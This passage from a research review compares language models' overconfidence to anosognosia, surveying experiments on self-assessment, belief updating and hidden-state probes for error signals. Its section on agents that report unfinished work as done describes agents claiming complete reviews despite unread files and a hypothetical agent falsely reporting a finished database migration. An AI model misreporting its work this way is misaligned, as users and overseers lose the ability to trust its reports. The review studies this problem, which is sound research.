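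All the models were overconfident despite the warning, but most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance would. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and the AUROC appeared to improve. Neither trend appeared in the GPT or Llama families, so a more capable model does not necessarily have a more accurate view of its abilities.

### Nine contracts

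In the second experiment, each model played a software contractor. It gained a dollar for each program that passed its tests and lost a dollar for each that failed. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined the work. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result and its running total.

To give every model an even chance on each contract, the researchers used 271 tasks that all the models could solve and 193 that none could. They built one sequence of tasks for each of the 512 possible orders of success and failure over nine contracts. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so the researchers replaced the tasks that did not fit those two models. At every position, half of the 512 contracts were solvable. A model that knew its own abilities perfectly would state an average chance of success of 50%, accept half the contracts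 and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average.

GPT-4.1's stated chance of success and the share of contracts it accepted barely changed between the first contract and the ninth, so its profit stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract and started to make money, though its stated chance of success fell much less. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned far more by the end. More capable models usually learned better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

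A model that dislikes losses can become much choosier while barely changing its stated chances of success. Suppose it accepts only contracts it rates above 70%, and is indifferent at exactly 70%. If its present wealth has a value of 0 and gaining a dollar has a value of 1, then the value x of losing a dollar must satisfy 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × x = 0. This makes x about −2.33, so losing a dollar matters more than twice as much to the model as gaining one. Now suppose it rates its first contracts between 71% and 79% and accepts them all. After a few failures, its ratings drop by ten points. It will now decline similar contracts, although it still claims an average chance of 65%.

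Barkan and colleagues found that the models behaved roughly this way. For each model and each level of wealth, they looked for the threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and the models kept to their thresholds quite consistently. All the models were risk-averse. Their choices were approximately rational given their stated chances of success, but those chances were too high, so the choices were not the best available.

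Becoming choosier also explains why the models' profits rose even though they had hardly improved at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. A model that accepts every contract gains nothing from its ability to rank them, but it starts to profit from that ability once it declines the half it rates lowest.

However, the prompt told the models that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident", and that they should be "more judicious in the future". A model that declined more contracts may simply have been following this instruction. It is harder to explain why GPT-4.1 changed so little despite being told that failure indicated overconfidence.

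### What an announced failure rules out

After a failure, the model was told that its submission had failed at least one test, so it did not have to detect the error itself. If it still overestimated its chances on the next contract, the reason cannot be that it failed to detect the error. This resembles the bedside examination in which the doctor lifts the patient's arm and lets it drop, except that the model has no damaged senses that could distort its perception of the result.

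One could object that a model does not necessarily use every message in its conversation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) gives an example from six small models working as agents, which act by writing calls, or lines of text that tell a program to do something. When the researchers added a failed call and its error message to the conversation, all six models became more likely to write the same call again. The share of their first-choice responses that reproduced the call exactly rose from zero before the failure to 19% after it.

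The models repeated the failed call mainly because it was now in the text, and language models tend to repeat text they have just seen. They still tended to repeat it when the researchers replaced the error message with a neutral one. The content of the error message had a small effect, which in some settings made the models less likely to repeat the call, but copying had a much larger one. The agent's behaviour reveals very little about what it would say of the method if asked, although someone reading the transcript might conclude that it was refusing to learn that the method did not work.

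Copying is unlikely to explain the contract results, because each contract was a new task that required a new estimate. But the earlier estimates remained in the conversation, so a model that said 80% the first time might have kept saying 80% partly because that number was already there. This would be neither a monitoring failure nor a firm belief, and it could produce GPT-4.1's flat line.

Even when telling a model its results lowers its confidence, the model may not have learned which things it is bad at. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to remember the source of word pairs and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Corrective feedback reduced the odds of a higher rating by about 14%, but after the researchers controlled for other factors, the ratings did not depend on whether the answer was right. The models became more cautious in general, and the contractors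 that became choosier while their AUROC barely improved may have done the same.

### Is it irrational to stay overconfident?

By the ninth contract, a model that had accepted every contract had seen an average of four successes and four failures, yet every model still put its chance of success above 50%. This doesn't by itself show a failure to update, because a rational agent would do the same if it had good reason to start with a high estimate.

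Suppose a model expects to solve 80% of tasks, and holds that belief as strongly as if it had already tried ten similar tasks and solved eight. It then solves four of eight new tasks. Combining the two records gives 12 successes in 18 attempts, so its estimate falls to about 67%. The new results alone would suggest 50%, so the model has closed 13 points of a 30-point gap. Its update weight is 8/18, or 0.44, because eight of the 18 attempts are new. The model revises its belief correctly but is still overconfident by 17 points.

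The answer depends on how much past experience the starting belief represents. If it represents only two tasks, the same eight results lower the estimate to 56%. If it represents 200, they lower it only to about 79%. We can also work backwards from the fall in a model's estimate to the amount of past experience that would justify it. A model that went from 80% to 79% would be behaving as if it had already attempted about 230 similar tasks. Nothing in the contract experiment could have given a model that much evidence about its own record, so an estimate that changes as little as GPT-4.1's is hard to defend, unlike one that falls to 65% or 70%.

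The size of the fall does not show whether the starting belief was reasonable. Barkan and colleagues' first experiment suggests that it was not, because all the models overestimated their success on the full set of 1,140 tasks before they were offered any contracts. The contract prompt also warned that some jobs were very challenging, so a careful contractor might have started below its usual estimate. A model can therefore start with a wrong estimate and still revise it by the right amount, which is a different fault from the one the belief-updating account of anosognosia describes.

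A more useful test would compare a model's estimates after different sequences of results, which the averages hide. In one of every 256 sequences, the first eight contracts are all unsolvable, and the model in the example should end at 8/18, or 44%. In another, all eight are solvable and it should end at 16/18, or 89%. Because the calculation is linear, the average over all the sequences is still 67%. Barkan and colleagues report only that average, so we cannot tell whether a model's estimates differed after a run of failures and a run of successes. A model might, like a patient who remembers only his good days, raise its estimate after each success and ignore each failure.

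Declining contracts adds another complication, because a model learns nothing about the ones it turns down, and its record improves as it becomes choosier. If our model accepts only four of the first eight contracts and solves three, the same addition gives 11/14, or 79%, almost where it began. A model that understood the situation would allow for the contracts it had declined. But people often overlook this kind of selection too, and a model that does so has made an error of inference that isn't specific to how it views itself.

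### How models and people update beliefs in general

Models that are slow to revise beliefs about their own abilities may be slow to revise other beliefs too. Recent studies have compared models' revisions with those that Bayes' theorem requires, with mixed results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model revised its beliefs about general propositions too little, although larger models came closer to the correct amount. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B revised its beliefs by about the right amount in the early rounds of a repeated game but too little in later rounds, which are the better parallel to a ninth contract.

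By contrast, *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven models on tasks that included coin tosses, and some of the larger ones updated too much. After a run of heads, they made extreme predictions when the evidence justified only moderate ones. If the same models barely changed their predictions after a run of failed contracts, slow updating in general could not explain it, and a special resistance to bad news about themselves would become more plausible. Nobody has made that comparison in the contract experiment.

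People don't update their beliefs perfectly either. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) asked participants to judge how accurate an AI system was as they saw more of its answers. They revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' theorem prescribes. In the worked example, half the correct revision would leave the estimate at 73%. The participants were judging a machine and had no pride at stake, so we should expect some under-updating in healthy people, even without anosognosia.

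### Rating progress during a long task

To test whether models notice for themselves that something has gone wrong, researchers need tasks where evidence accumulates as the model works. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified test. For each repair, a model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a piece of Python. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave another estimate after submitting its repair.

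The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each problem, but for most models they did not. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. For four of the ten models, all four made by OpenAI, the final estimate was significantly better than the first at separating repairs that worked from repairs that failed. Models that reasoned privately before answering did no better than models that did not.

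The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so in the early steps their estimates became better at distinguishing success from failure. Their confidence rose more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, but by the later steps it had caught up enough to make the estimates worse than at the start. Several of these models recovered when the researchers asked them to assess the repair they had submitted. They seem to have used more of whatever they could have known about their failures when asked about the finished work.

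Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend when they asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a task. Average confidence fell in all three models, a pattern they call "cold feet". In Claude Opus 4.5 it fell from 58% to 17%, below the true success rate of 27%. Confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points), so the drop was not a reaction to mistakes.

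The two experiments differ in several ways that could account for this. Barkan and colleagues asked an agent about its own work in the same conversation, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy, which saw the record of another agent's attempt. Kaddour and colleagues also told the copy to look for signs of confusion, and it may have found them because any half-finished repair contains false starts. Neither experiment suggests that the changes in confidence depended much on real errors.

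In smaller models, confidence ratings can appear to track success even if the model hasn't detected any errors. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) had small Qwen models state their confidence at each step of household tasks in a text simulation. Across repeated attempts at the same task, which controls for difficulty, stated confidence predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.65. A rule based only on the number of steps taken did better, with an AUROC as high as 0.75. Longer attempts are more likely to fail, so a model could predict failure from the step count without noticing any particular error. In a check on 64 tasks, the smaller model also gave exactly 50% before its first step every time, which looks more like a stock answer than an estimate.

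### Newer models

The newest models in the contract experiment were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. No one appears to have published a repetition with models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether those models would lower their estimates further. The experiment also ran with private reasoning switched off. Barkan and colleagues suggest repeating it with tasks too long for a model to finish in its private reasoning before stating a prediction.

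Several studies from 2026 measure self-assessment without showing the models any results. Kaddour and colleagues compared estimates made before any code was written with estimates made by a reviewer of the finished patch. The earlier estimates were slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures for all three models, with AUROCs of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. With 100 tasks, differences this small could easily be due to chance, but it is odd that seeing the patch did not help.

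One of their examples, a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, suggests why. Before the work, the model gave a 45% chance of success and listed not knowing the setting's exact name as the main risk. When it reviewed a patch that used a plausible name, it gave 82%, but the patch failed. Seeing finished code seems to have raised the model's estimate even though the code had not removed the risk.

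*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked models to say yes or no to whether they could solve each problem before they tried it, on tests of reading, law, mathematics and science. How often a model said yes had little to do with how well it performed. Models that were more confident than others on one test also tended to be more confident on the rest. A model's estimate before a task may therefore depend more on its general style than on any representation of its skill at that task. If so, the starting figure of 80% in the worked example is a habit, and it may be wrong to ask how many tasks it is worth.

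*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, up to GPT-5, with 36 people. The tests included matching confidence to accuracy on difficult science questions and saying afterwards whether one knew how to solve a problem. The best model scored slightly above the human average on the whole benchmark, but most models scored well below people on metacognition, the ability to monitor and judge one's own thinking. These one-off scores could reveal a poor starting estimate or poor monitoring, but not whether a model revises its view after failing.

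### Agents that report unfinished work as done

The practical worry is that agents will tell users a job is finished when it is not. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents that had left files unread usually reported a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Kaddour and colleagues found that a reviewer running on the same model as the programmer gave 72% of non-working code patches at least a 70% chance of being correct. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered that share to 45%.

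That change in the prompt helps show what went wrong. In one case, a patch for an online library was supposed to make a book identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible-looking one-line addition and gave it 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer read further, found that the code that assembles the results would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. Both reviewers could read the same files, so the first missed the error because it had not looked in the right place.

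The instruction affected the models differently. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's ratings of good patches by 11 points and of bad patches by 12, without making the model any better at finding faults. Rescaling its original ratings would have calibrated it better. Gemini's ratings fell by 5 points for good patches and 18 for bad, and Claude's by 8 and 16. We would expect this if these two models had detected some errors they would otherwise have missed, but with so few tasks, neither difference was statistically significant.

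A user's complaint contains much less information than self-ratings taken before and after a task. Suppose a user reports that an agent claimed to have moved a customer database to a new server, but three tables were missing. The agent may never have compared the two databases, or it may have compared them and misread the output. It may have noticed the missing tables and not mentioned them in its summary. Or the conversation may have grown so long that an early error message was no longer in the agent's context. Each of these would produce the same false claim, and even the full log may not show which one happened.

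A complaint also cannot show a belief-updating failure, because that requires a second claim from the agent. The user would have to tell the agent about the missing tables, ask how likely it is to succeed with the next database, and know how it would have answered before it was told. Most users instead correct the mistake and move on, or start a new conversation in which the agent has no record of the failure.

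We also can't tell from complaints how common the problem is. Imagine that an agent does 100 jobs, finishes 60, and reports 95 as finished, including all 60 that are. Of its 95 claims, 35 are false, or 37%. But it made a false claim about 35 of the 40 jobs it failed, or 88%. Users can use the first figure to judge how far to trust the word "done", while the second is closer to what researchers need to study self-monitoring, so a developer that publishes a single rate has to say which it is. Users will report fewer than 35 cases, because they find a false claim only if they check the work, and the omissions that are hardest to see are also the ones the agent is most likely to have missed.

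## Whether models register their own errors internally

When a model falsely reports success, its hidden states may contain evidence of whether it detected the failure. If a probe can predict from these states that an answer is wrong, the states must differ between the model's successes and failures, even when its stated confidence barely does. The equivalent in a patient with anosognosia for paralysis would be a sign that the brain reacts when the arm fails to move. Probing a model is easy, but the result is hard to interpret because a probe can succeed even if the model has not noticed any error.

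### Predicting wrong solutions from hidden states

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied models that write out their reasoning step by step before answering. Each model attempted 100 mathematics problems. For each solution, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) and marked the solution wrong if its final answer was wrong. They then trained a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a solution is wrong from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. They did this at several layers and kept the one where it worked best.

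On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, had an AUROC of 0.95. The model's own confidence ratings were much less informative, with an AUROC of 0.67. Out of 5, they averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. For 65% of the wrong solutions, the model's rating was at least 4 while the probe's estimated chance of error was above one half. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their reasoning errors internally but express confidence anyway.

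Qwen2.5-3B gave by far the best result of the five models that they tested on new problems:

| Model | Share of problems solved | AUROC within the 100 training problems | AUROC on 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |

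Yuan and colleagues calculated the scores within the training problems by training each probe on four fifths of the problems, testing it on the remaining fifth, and rotating the fifths. These scores are probably too high, because the researchers also used them to pick the best layer. The smallest model's score fell by almost 0.2 on new problems, while those of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama rose by 0.07 and 0.11, so scores from 100 problems are also noisy. The researchers report only scores within the training problems for the other four models, including the largest, which has 72 billion weights and scored 0.977.

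The probe also predicted Qwen2.5-3B's final result using only the hidden state after the first reasoning step, with an AUROC of 0.79. That estimate comes from just 89 solutions, and its margin of error runs from 0.63 to 0.84. On the same 89 solutions, the probe applied to the complete solution reached 0.80, well below the 0.95 it achieved on the larger test.

For the comparison with anosognosia, the early signal is weaker evidence than a late one, although Yuan and colleagues treat it as especially strong evidence that the model knows it will fail. A comparator detects an error by comparing a prediction with a result, and after one step there may not yet be any error to detect. A signal at that point is a forecast, much like a prior estimate. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit error detection better, because the gap between the probe's scores for its wrong and right solutions grew from 0.11 to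 0.38 as the solutions went on.

### What else a probe can read

The probe might recognise hard problems rather than errors. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 algebra problems and 20 of 100 geometry problems. A probe that uses only the subject, and rates every geometry solution as more likely to be wrong than every algebra solution, has an AUROC of 0.85 without detecting any errors in the solutions themselves.

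To test whether the probe was detecting only problem difficulty, Yuan and colleagues had models solve each of 50 problems five times and kept the problems with both right and wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-3B had 18 such problems, and the probe gave its wrong solutions an average error score of 0.48, against 0.28 for the right ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama showed similar differences, so the probe was detecting more than difficulty in these models. But 0.48 is just under the 0.5 threshold for predicting an error. The probe flagged 65% of wrong solutions in the main test, and it may therefore have flagged many of them because the problem was hard.

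The control failed for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only model in the study trained to reason at length before answering. The difference was in the wrong direction and not statistically significant (P = 0.447). Only 14 of its problems had mixed results, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. But until someone repeats it with more problems, this model's AUROC of 0.85 could come entirely from problem difficulty. That matters because nearly all of the newest models are of this type.

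Another possibility is that the evidence of error is visible in the text. Yuan and colleagues trained a second classifier on the words of the first step, and it reached only 0.59, against 0.79 for the hidden states. They take the difference as a measure of what the model conceals. However, their text classifier scored each word by how often it occurred and how rare it was elsewhere, ignoring word order. It would score "3 × 5 = 15" and "15 × 5 = 3" much the same, so it could not have found an arithmetic error of this kind, which a reader would easily see.

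In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a small model that runs the same layers four times for each token. He gave it logic puzzles and probed its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion. The probe had an AUROC of 0.76. A language model that he trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so a large part of the information was in the text.

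Kirin also found that difficulty explained only part of the result. On 1,164 further puzzles, simple facts about the question, combined with the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words, predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. But when he compared a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. This comparison used only 73 pairs, so the true figure could be considerably higher or lower.

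One of his checks raises a further doubt about probes that read the last token. On a set of school mathematics problems, 60.6% of the model's answers counted as correct when he limited them to 224 tokens. When he allowed 448, 94.2% of the answers he could score were correct. Many of the earlier "errors" were solutions cut off by the limit. A solution that stops mid-sentence leaves a different hidden state from one that ends with an answer, and a probe would easily detect the difference. If some of the wrong solutions in Yuan and colleagues' experiment were cut off this way, the 0.95 partly reflects the detection of unfinished solutions.

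### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues then asked whether the signal could help a model to reason better:

- They subtracted the direction that the probe associates with error from the hidden states while the model was working, a technique known as steering. This raised accuracy by 4 percentage points at best, and at full strength it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's by 6.
- They generated up to 12 solutions per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 solutions, Qwen2.5-3B was right 62% of the time, while a simple majority vote was right 75% of the time.
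- They made the model try again. When it always retried, accuracy fell by 3 points. When it retried only after solutions that really were wrong, accuracy rose by 1.
- They replaced hidden states in a new attempt with those from a correct solution to the same problem, a technique known as patching. Accuracy fell from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of old and new states reduced it to zero.

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", and compare it to a thermometer, which measures a fever but cannot cure it. The patching result supports this poorly, because an accuracy of zero suggests that the intervention broke the model's reasoning altogether. The other results do show that the signal helps little in finding better answers.

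None of the four experiments measured the model's stated confidence after the change. We would need that measurement because a signal could determine whether a model says "I got this wrong" without helping it get anything right, just as a patient who becomes aware of his paralysis still cannot move his arm. Yuan and colleagues showed that they could not use the signal to improve reasoning, but left open whether it affects self-report.

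### The line break after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues did test the effect on self-report in their study of how models check their answers. They asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions. They then showed it each question with its answer, followed by a line break and an instruction to say Y or N according to whether the answer was correct.

The researchers looked at the hidden state at the line break because the line break comes after the question and answer but before the request for a judgement. A language model processes text from left to right, so any judgement in that hidden state is one the model made before reading the request. Finding one would be like finding that a patient's brain had registered a failed movement before the doctor asked about it.

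A probe trained on this hidden state predicted whether the model would say Y or N with an AUROC of 0.99 over all the questions. On the questions the model had answered wrongly, the probe still reached 0.96, while the model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer together reached 0.72. So the model's verdict was almost settled by the time it got to the instruction, and it had information about the answer that its stated confidence did not fully reflect.

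The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model favoured Y over N, 0.60 with its stated confidence, 0.46 with whether its answer was correct, and 0.21 with the probability it had given that answer. The signal therefore tracks the model's assessment of its answer much more closely than the answer's correctness.

Yuan and colleagues trained their probe to predict whether solutions were wrong, while Kumaran and colleagues trained theirs to predict what the model would say about its answers. This difference matters because the model's judgments were often mistaken, and it accepted 68% of its wrong answers.

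To test whether the signal affects the verdict, the researchers destroyed the information about the answer by replacing its tokens with averages from other questions. The model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′ (which is 0 when the model says yes equally often to both), fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original hidden state at the line break alone, in a layer about halfway through the model, and d′ rose to 0.89, recovering about three quarters of the loss.

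They also restored hidden states at two positions after the line break. Probes could predict the verdict from the states at those positions, but restoring those states did not affect the verdict. The same information was therefore readable at several positions but affected the verdict at only some of them.

When the researchers blanked out the hidden state at the line break, the model judged its answers as well as before, because the last token of the answer carried much the same information. Blanking out both impaired its judgment more than blanking out the last token alone. At one layer, d′ was 0.31 with both blanked out and 0.82 with only the last token blanked out.

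Some of the same researchers had already tested the effect on stated confidence. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), steering the hidden state at the line break raises or lowers the confidence the model then states, but steering at the first token of the answer does not. Yuan and colleagues' study lacks this kind of test.

The verdict also affected whether the model changed its answer. When asked for a second answer, it changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only 27% of those it had accepted. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. When the model rejects a wrong answer and then changes it, it can reasonably be said to have registered the error.

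Gemma also judged its own answers more leniently, accepting 59% of its own wrong answers on a subset of the questions but only 31% of plausible wrong answers that the prompt attributed to a "candidate". This resembles the behavior of the patients who could see that the examiner would have trouble walking with the same condition. But the difference may be due to question difficulty, because Gemma's own errors were on questions it could not answer correctly, while the planted wrong answers were for questions it could mostly answer correctly.

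The answers in this experiment were only a few tokens long, and the model wrote them without reasoning. A coding agent's work might cover hundreds of steps with no single line break that sums them up, and nobody has shown that a similar signal forms during such work.

### How much hidden states add to what is visible outside

If a model's hidden states contain a private record of its errors, adding them should improve error predictions that already use all of the model's output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this improvement for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to name the official codes of attack techniques or software weaknesses, and an answer was wrong if it contained a code that did not exist. The other was a multiple-choice test.

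The baseline classifier used the question, the answer, its length and format, the probabilities of its words, and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC on the code task by about 0.004 for each model (from 0.971 to 0.975 for Llama). On the multiple-choice test, after the classifier had also been given Llama's explanation, adding hidden states raised Llama's AUROC by 0.039, from 0.769 to 0.808. Qwen's gain was 0.028.

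The hidden states looked much more impressive on their own, with an AUROC of 0.94 for Qwen on the code task. However, a classifier that saw only which codes Qwen had written reached 0.98, perhaps partly because the same invented codes could appear in both the training and test sets. A high AUROC for a probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is private.

The gain of 0.004 understates how much the hidden states helped on the code task. Llama's classifier was already within 0.029 of a perfect score, and the hidden states closed about 14% of that gap. They closed about 17% of the gap on the multiple-choice test, so their contribution was modest and similar in both tasks.

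Li and colleagues also count word probabilities as output, although a model computes them from its hidden states. A doctor has no comparable measure for a patient. If those probabilities already reveal most of what the hidden states do, the model's uncertainty is easy to see from outside, but the model may still have an error signal.

Other evidence favours the hidden states more clearly. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, trained error detectors on three sets of factual questions and tested them on three others. Their own detector combined hidden states with other internal signals. Classifiers that read only the text came within a few points of it on familiar kinds of question but fell far behind on the hardest of the unfamiliar ones, while it held up. The text classifiers had learned surface patterns that did not carry over,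 so the internal signals must reflect something more general about whether an answer is right. Liu and colleagues call their result predictive, not mechanistic, because it identifies where they could read the information but does not show how the model computes or uses it.

Probes sometimes also give more accurate probabilities than the model does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in an eight-billion-weight model that forecasts events. The average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities, which were overconfident above 50%. But the probe is trained on questions with known outcomes, so it can learn to lower the model's high probabilities even if nothing inside the model indicates that they are too high. A fairer comparison would use the same outcomes to rescale the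 model's stated probabilities before comparing them with the probe's.

### Whether a model knows itself better than another model does

One way to test for private knowledge is to compare what a model says about itself with what a very similar model says about it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) did this with 21 open models, the largest with 405 billion weights. A language model gives every sentence a probability, so the researchers could measure directly whether a model gave, say, "the cats sleep" a higher probability than "the cats sleeps". They could also ask the model which sentence was better English.

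If a model has privileged access to its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than another model's. But similarity could also produce this result, because models that learned from similar text give similar probabilities and a model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues therefore included pairs of models that differed only in their random starting point, and tested whether a model predicted itself better than its similarity to other models could explain.

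The models' answers gave no evidence of special access to their own probabilities. On 294 pairs of sentences about which the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's answers and any model's probabilities, including its own, never exceeded 0.25. After the researchers controlled for similarity between models, models predicted themselves slightly worse than expected. A second experiment, which asked models which of two words was the more likely continuation of a text, gave the same result. The models answered the grammar questions well, so they understood the task, but they seem to have drawn on general knowledge of English rather than on their own tendencies.

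Song and colleagues note that an earlier study by Binder and others did find privileged access in models trained to predict their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports finding none in a similar test. The researchers trained two models on claims about how each would respond if a prompt were different. The model that had learned about the other predicted it as well as the other predicted itself.

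Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. The probes used either that model's hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. On the full sets of questions, the model's own hidden states had little or no advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe on the other model could succeed by predicting whether that other model would answer correctly.

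On the questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own hidden states did about 5% better than the other model's for facts and no better for mathematics. The model does seem to have some private information about facts, perhaps a trace of whether it found the fact in its memory. The mathematical result is a reason not to read too much into Yuan and colleagues' probe, which also dealt with mathematics, although their probe read complete solutions and Ashuach and colleagues used only the questions.

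A model can register an error without privileged access, just as a patient can learn that he is paralysed by looking at his arm. A model that rereads its answer and finds a mistake has detected it, even if any other model would have found it too. These negative results weaken the closer analogy with the comparator, which works on a prediction that no outside observer has. They also concern knowledge of grammar and predictions of behaviour, so they provide little evidence about whether a model notices a failed attempt.

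### Readable information and registered errors

Researchers train a probe to detect errors using labels they supply, which the model does not have while it is running. The pattern the probe finds counts as an error signal only if the model's later layers use it as one, and a probe can be trained whether or not they do.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic and presented the chains to five small models as the models' own earlier work. A probe distinguished altered chains from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98, but it was close to chance at predicting which altered chains would end in a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence did not help predict wrong answers either, since nearly all the ratings fell at the two extremes and the answers were wrong about equally often at both.

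Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing but not saying, though "knowing" is a generous word. The altered chains contained different numbers from the unaltered ones, so a probe could have learned to recognise implausible values. The researchers partly answered this objection by training the probe on four kinds of error and showing that it could still detect a fifth. The models therefore probably represent something general about the chain not adding up. It is unclear whether they use this signal, which was about the same whether they went on to the right answer or the wrong one.

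A model can contain information about its errors that it never uses, contrary to the view that it would be unlikely to compute such information. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and information about errors can be a by-product. For example, a hidden state that identifies a problem as geometry carries some information about the model's chance of success, even if the model never makes that connection. Kumaran and colleagues also found positions where the information was readable but had no effect on the verdict.

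*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction in the hidden states that predicts accuracy is almost perpendicular to the one that goes with stated confidence. Their cosine is below 0.04, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the two signals are hardly more alike than chance. This fits the idea that the accuracy signal does not feed into stated confidence, but it doesn't prove it, because later layers can turn information in one direction into a change in another.

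The same paper describes a procedure that reads the accuracy signal with a probe and then steers the model's stated confidence to match. This made the model's statements four to seven times better calibrated, but it was the researchers' program that connected the signal to the statement. Similarly, a doctor could read a patient's brain activity and announce on his behalf that the arm had not moved, without making the patient any more aware of it.

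In some settings, models may have little unused information about their own errors. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines when a model declines to answer multiple-choice questions. The model's hidden state just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. After the researchers controlled for two measures of the model's confidence, the remaining information about correctness in its hidden state did not predict whether it would decline (0.51). The model acted on its confidence, which was a poor guide to whether it was correct.

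To show that a model has registered an error, researchers would need evidence of several kinds about the same signal:

- The signal should differ between right and wrong attempts at the same problem, and should appear after the mistake. Otherwise it may be a forecast based on difficulty.
- Strengthening or weakening it should change what the model says about the attempt while the answer itself stays the same. An equally large change in a random direction should not.
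- Removing it should make the model worse at admitting errors that it would otherwise have admitted.
- It should affect what the model does without being asked, such as whether it runs another test before reporting that a job is finished.

No one has yet found an internal signal that both tracks the truth accurately and influences what the model says. Kumaran and colleagues come closest. Restoring their signal at the line break changes the verdict, and removing it together with the last token of the answer makes the verdicts worse, but the signal tracks the truth only moderately. Yuan and colleagues' probe tracks the truth better, at least in Qwen2.5-3B, but has no demonstrated effect on what the model says. The accurate signals may be accurate mainly because researchers trained a probe to make them so.

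### What this means for the two explanations

If the probes mostly detect task difficulty, then the model has no internal signal that a particular attempt failed, and its overclaiming is a straightforward monitoring failure. The model resembles a patient who gets no usable feedback from his arm. We should then expect it to overclaim less when it gets outside evidence of whether the attempt worked, such as the result of a test it has to run before reporting.

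If a model has an accurate error signal that does not reach its self-report, its overclaiming is a monitoring failure, as it was for the patient GG, because the model cannot use the signal to judge itself. This can look like a belief-updating failure, as if the model knew it had failed and refused to believe it. The remedy would differ from that for other monitoring failures, however. More evidence would not help a model that already has it, but training the model to report what its hidden states contain might.

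*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* favours this second possibility, citing a 2026 finding that particular circuits inside a model raise its stated confidence when its answer is wrong. If so, something in the model counteracts the signal, rather than the signal merely fading on the way to the self-report. This would fit the idea that a strong intention overrides feedback from a paralysed arm better than the idea of a broken comparator.

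Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that Gemma's monitoring catches only some of its errors. Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers. In those cases monitoring failed, either because the model's evaluation was wrong or because the evaluation was too weak to overcome a general tendency to say yes. Monitoring worked for the other 32%, and the model usually tried a different answer.

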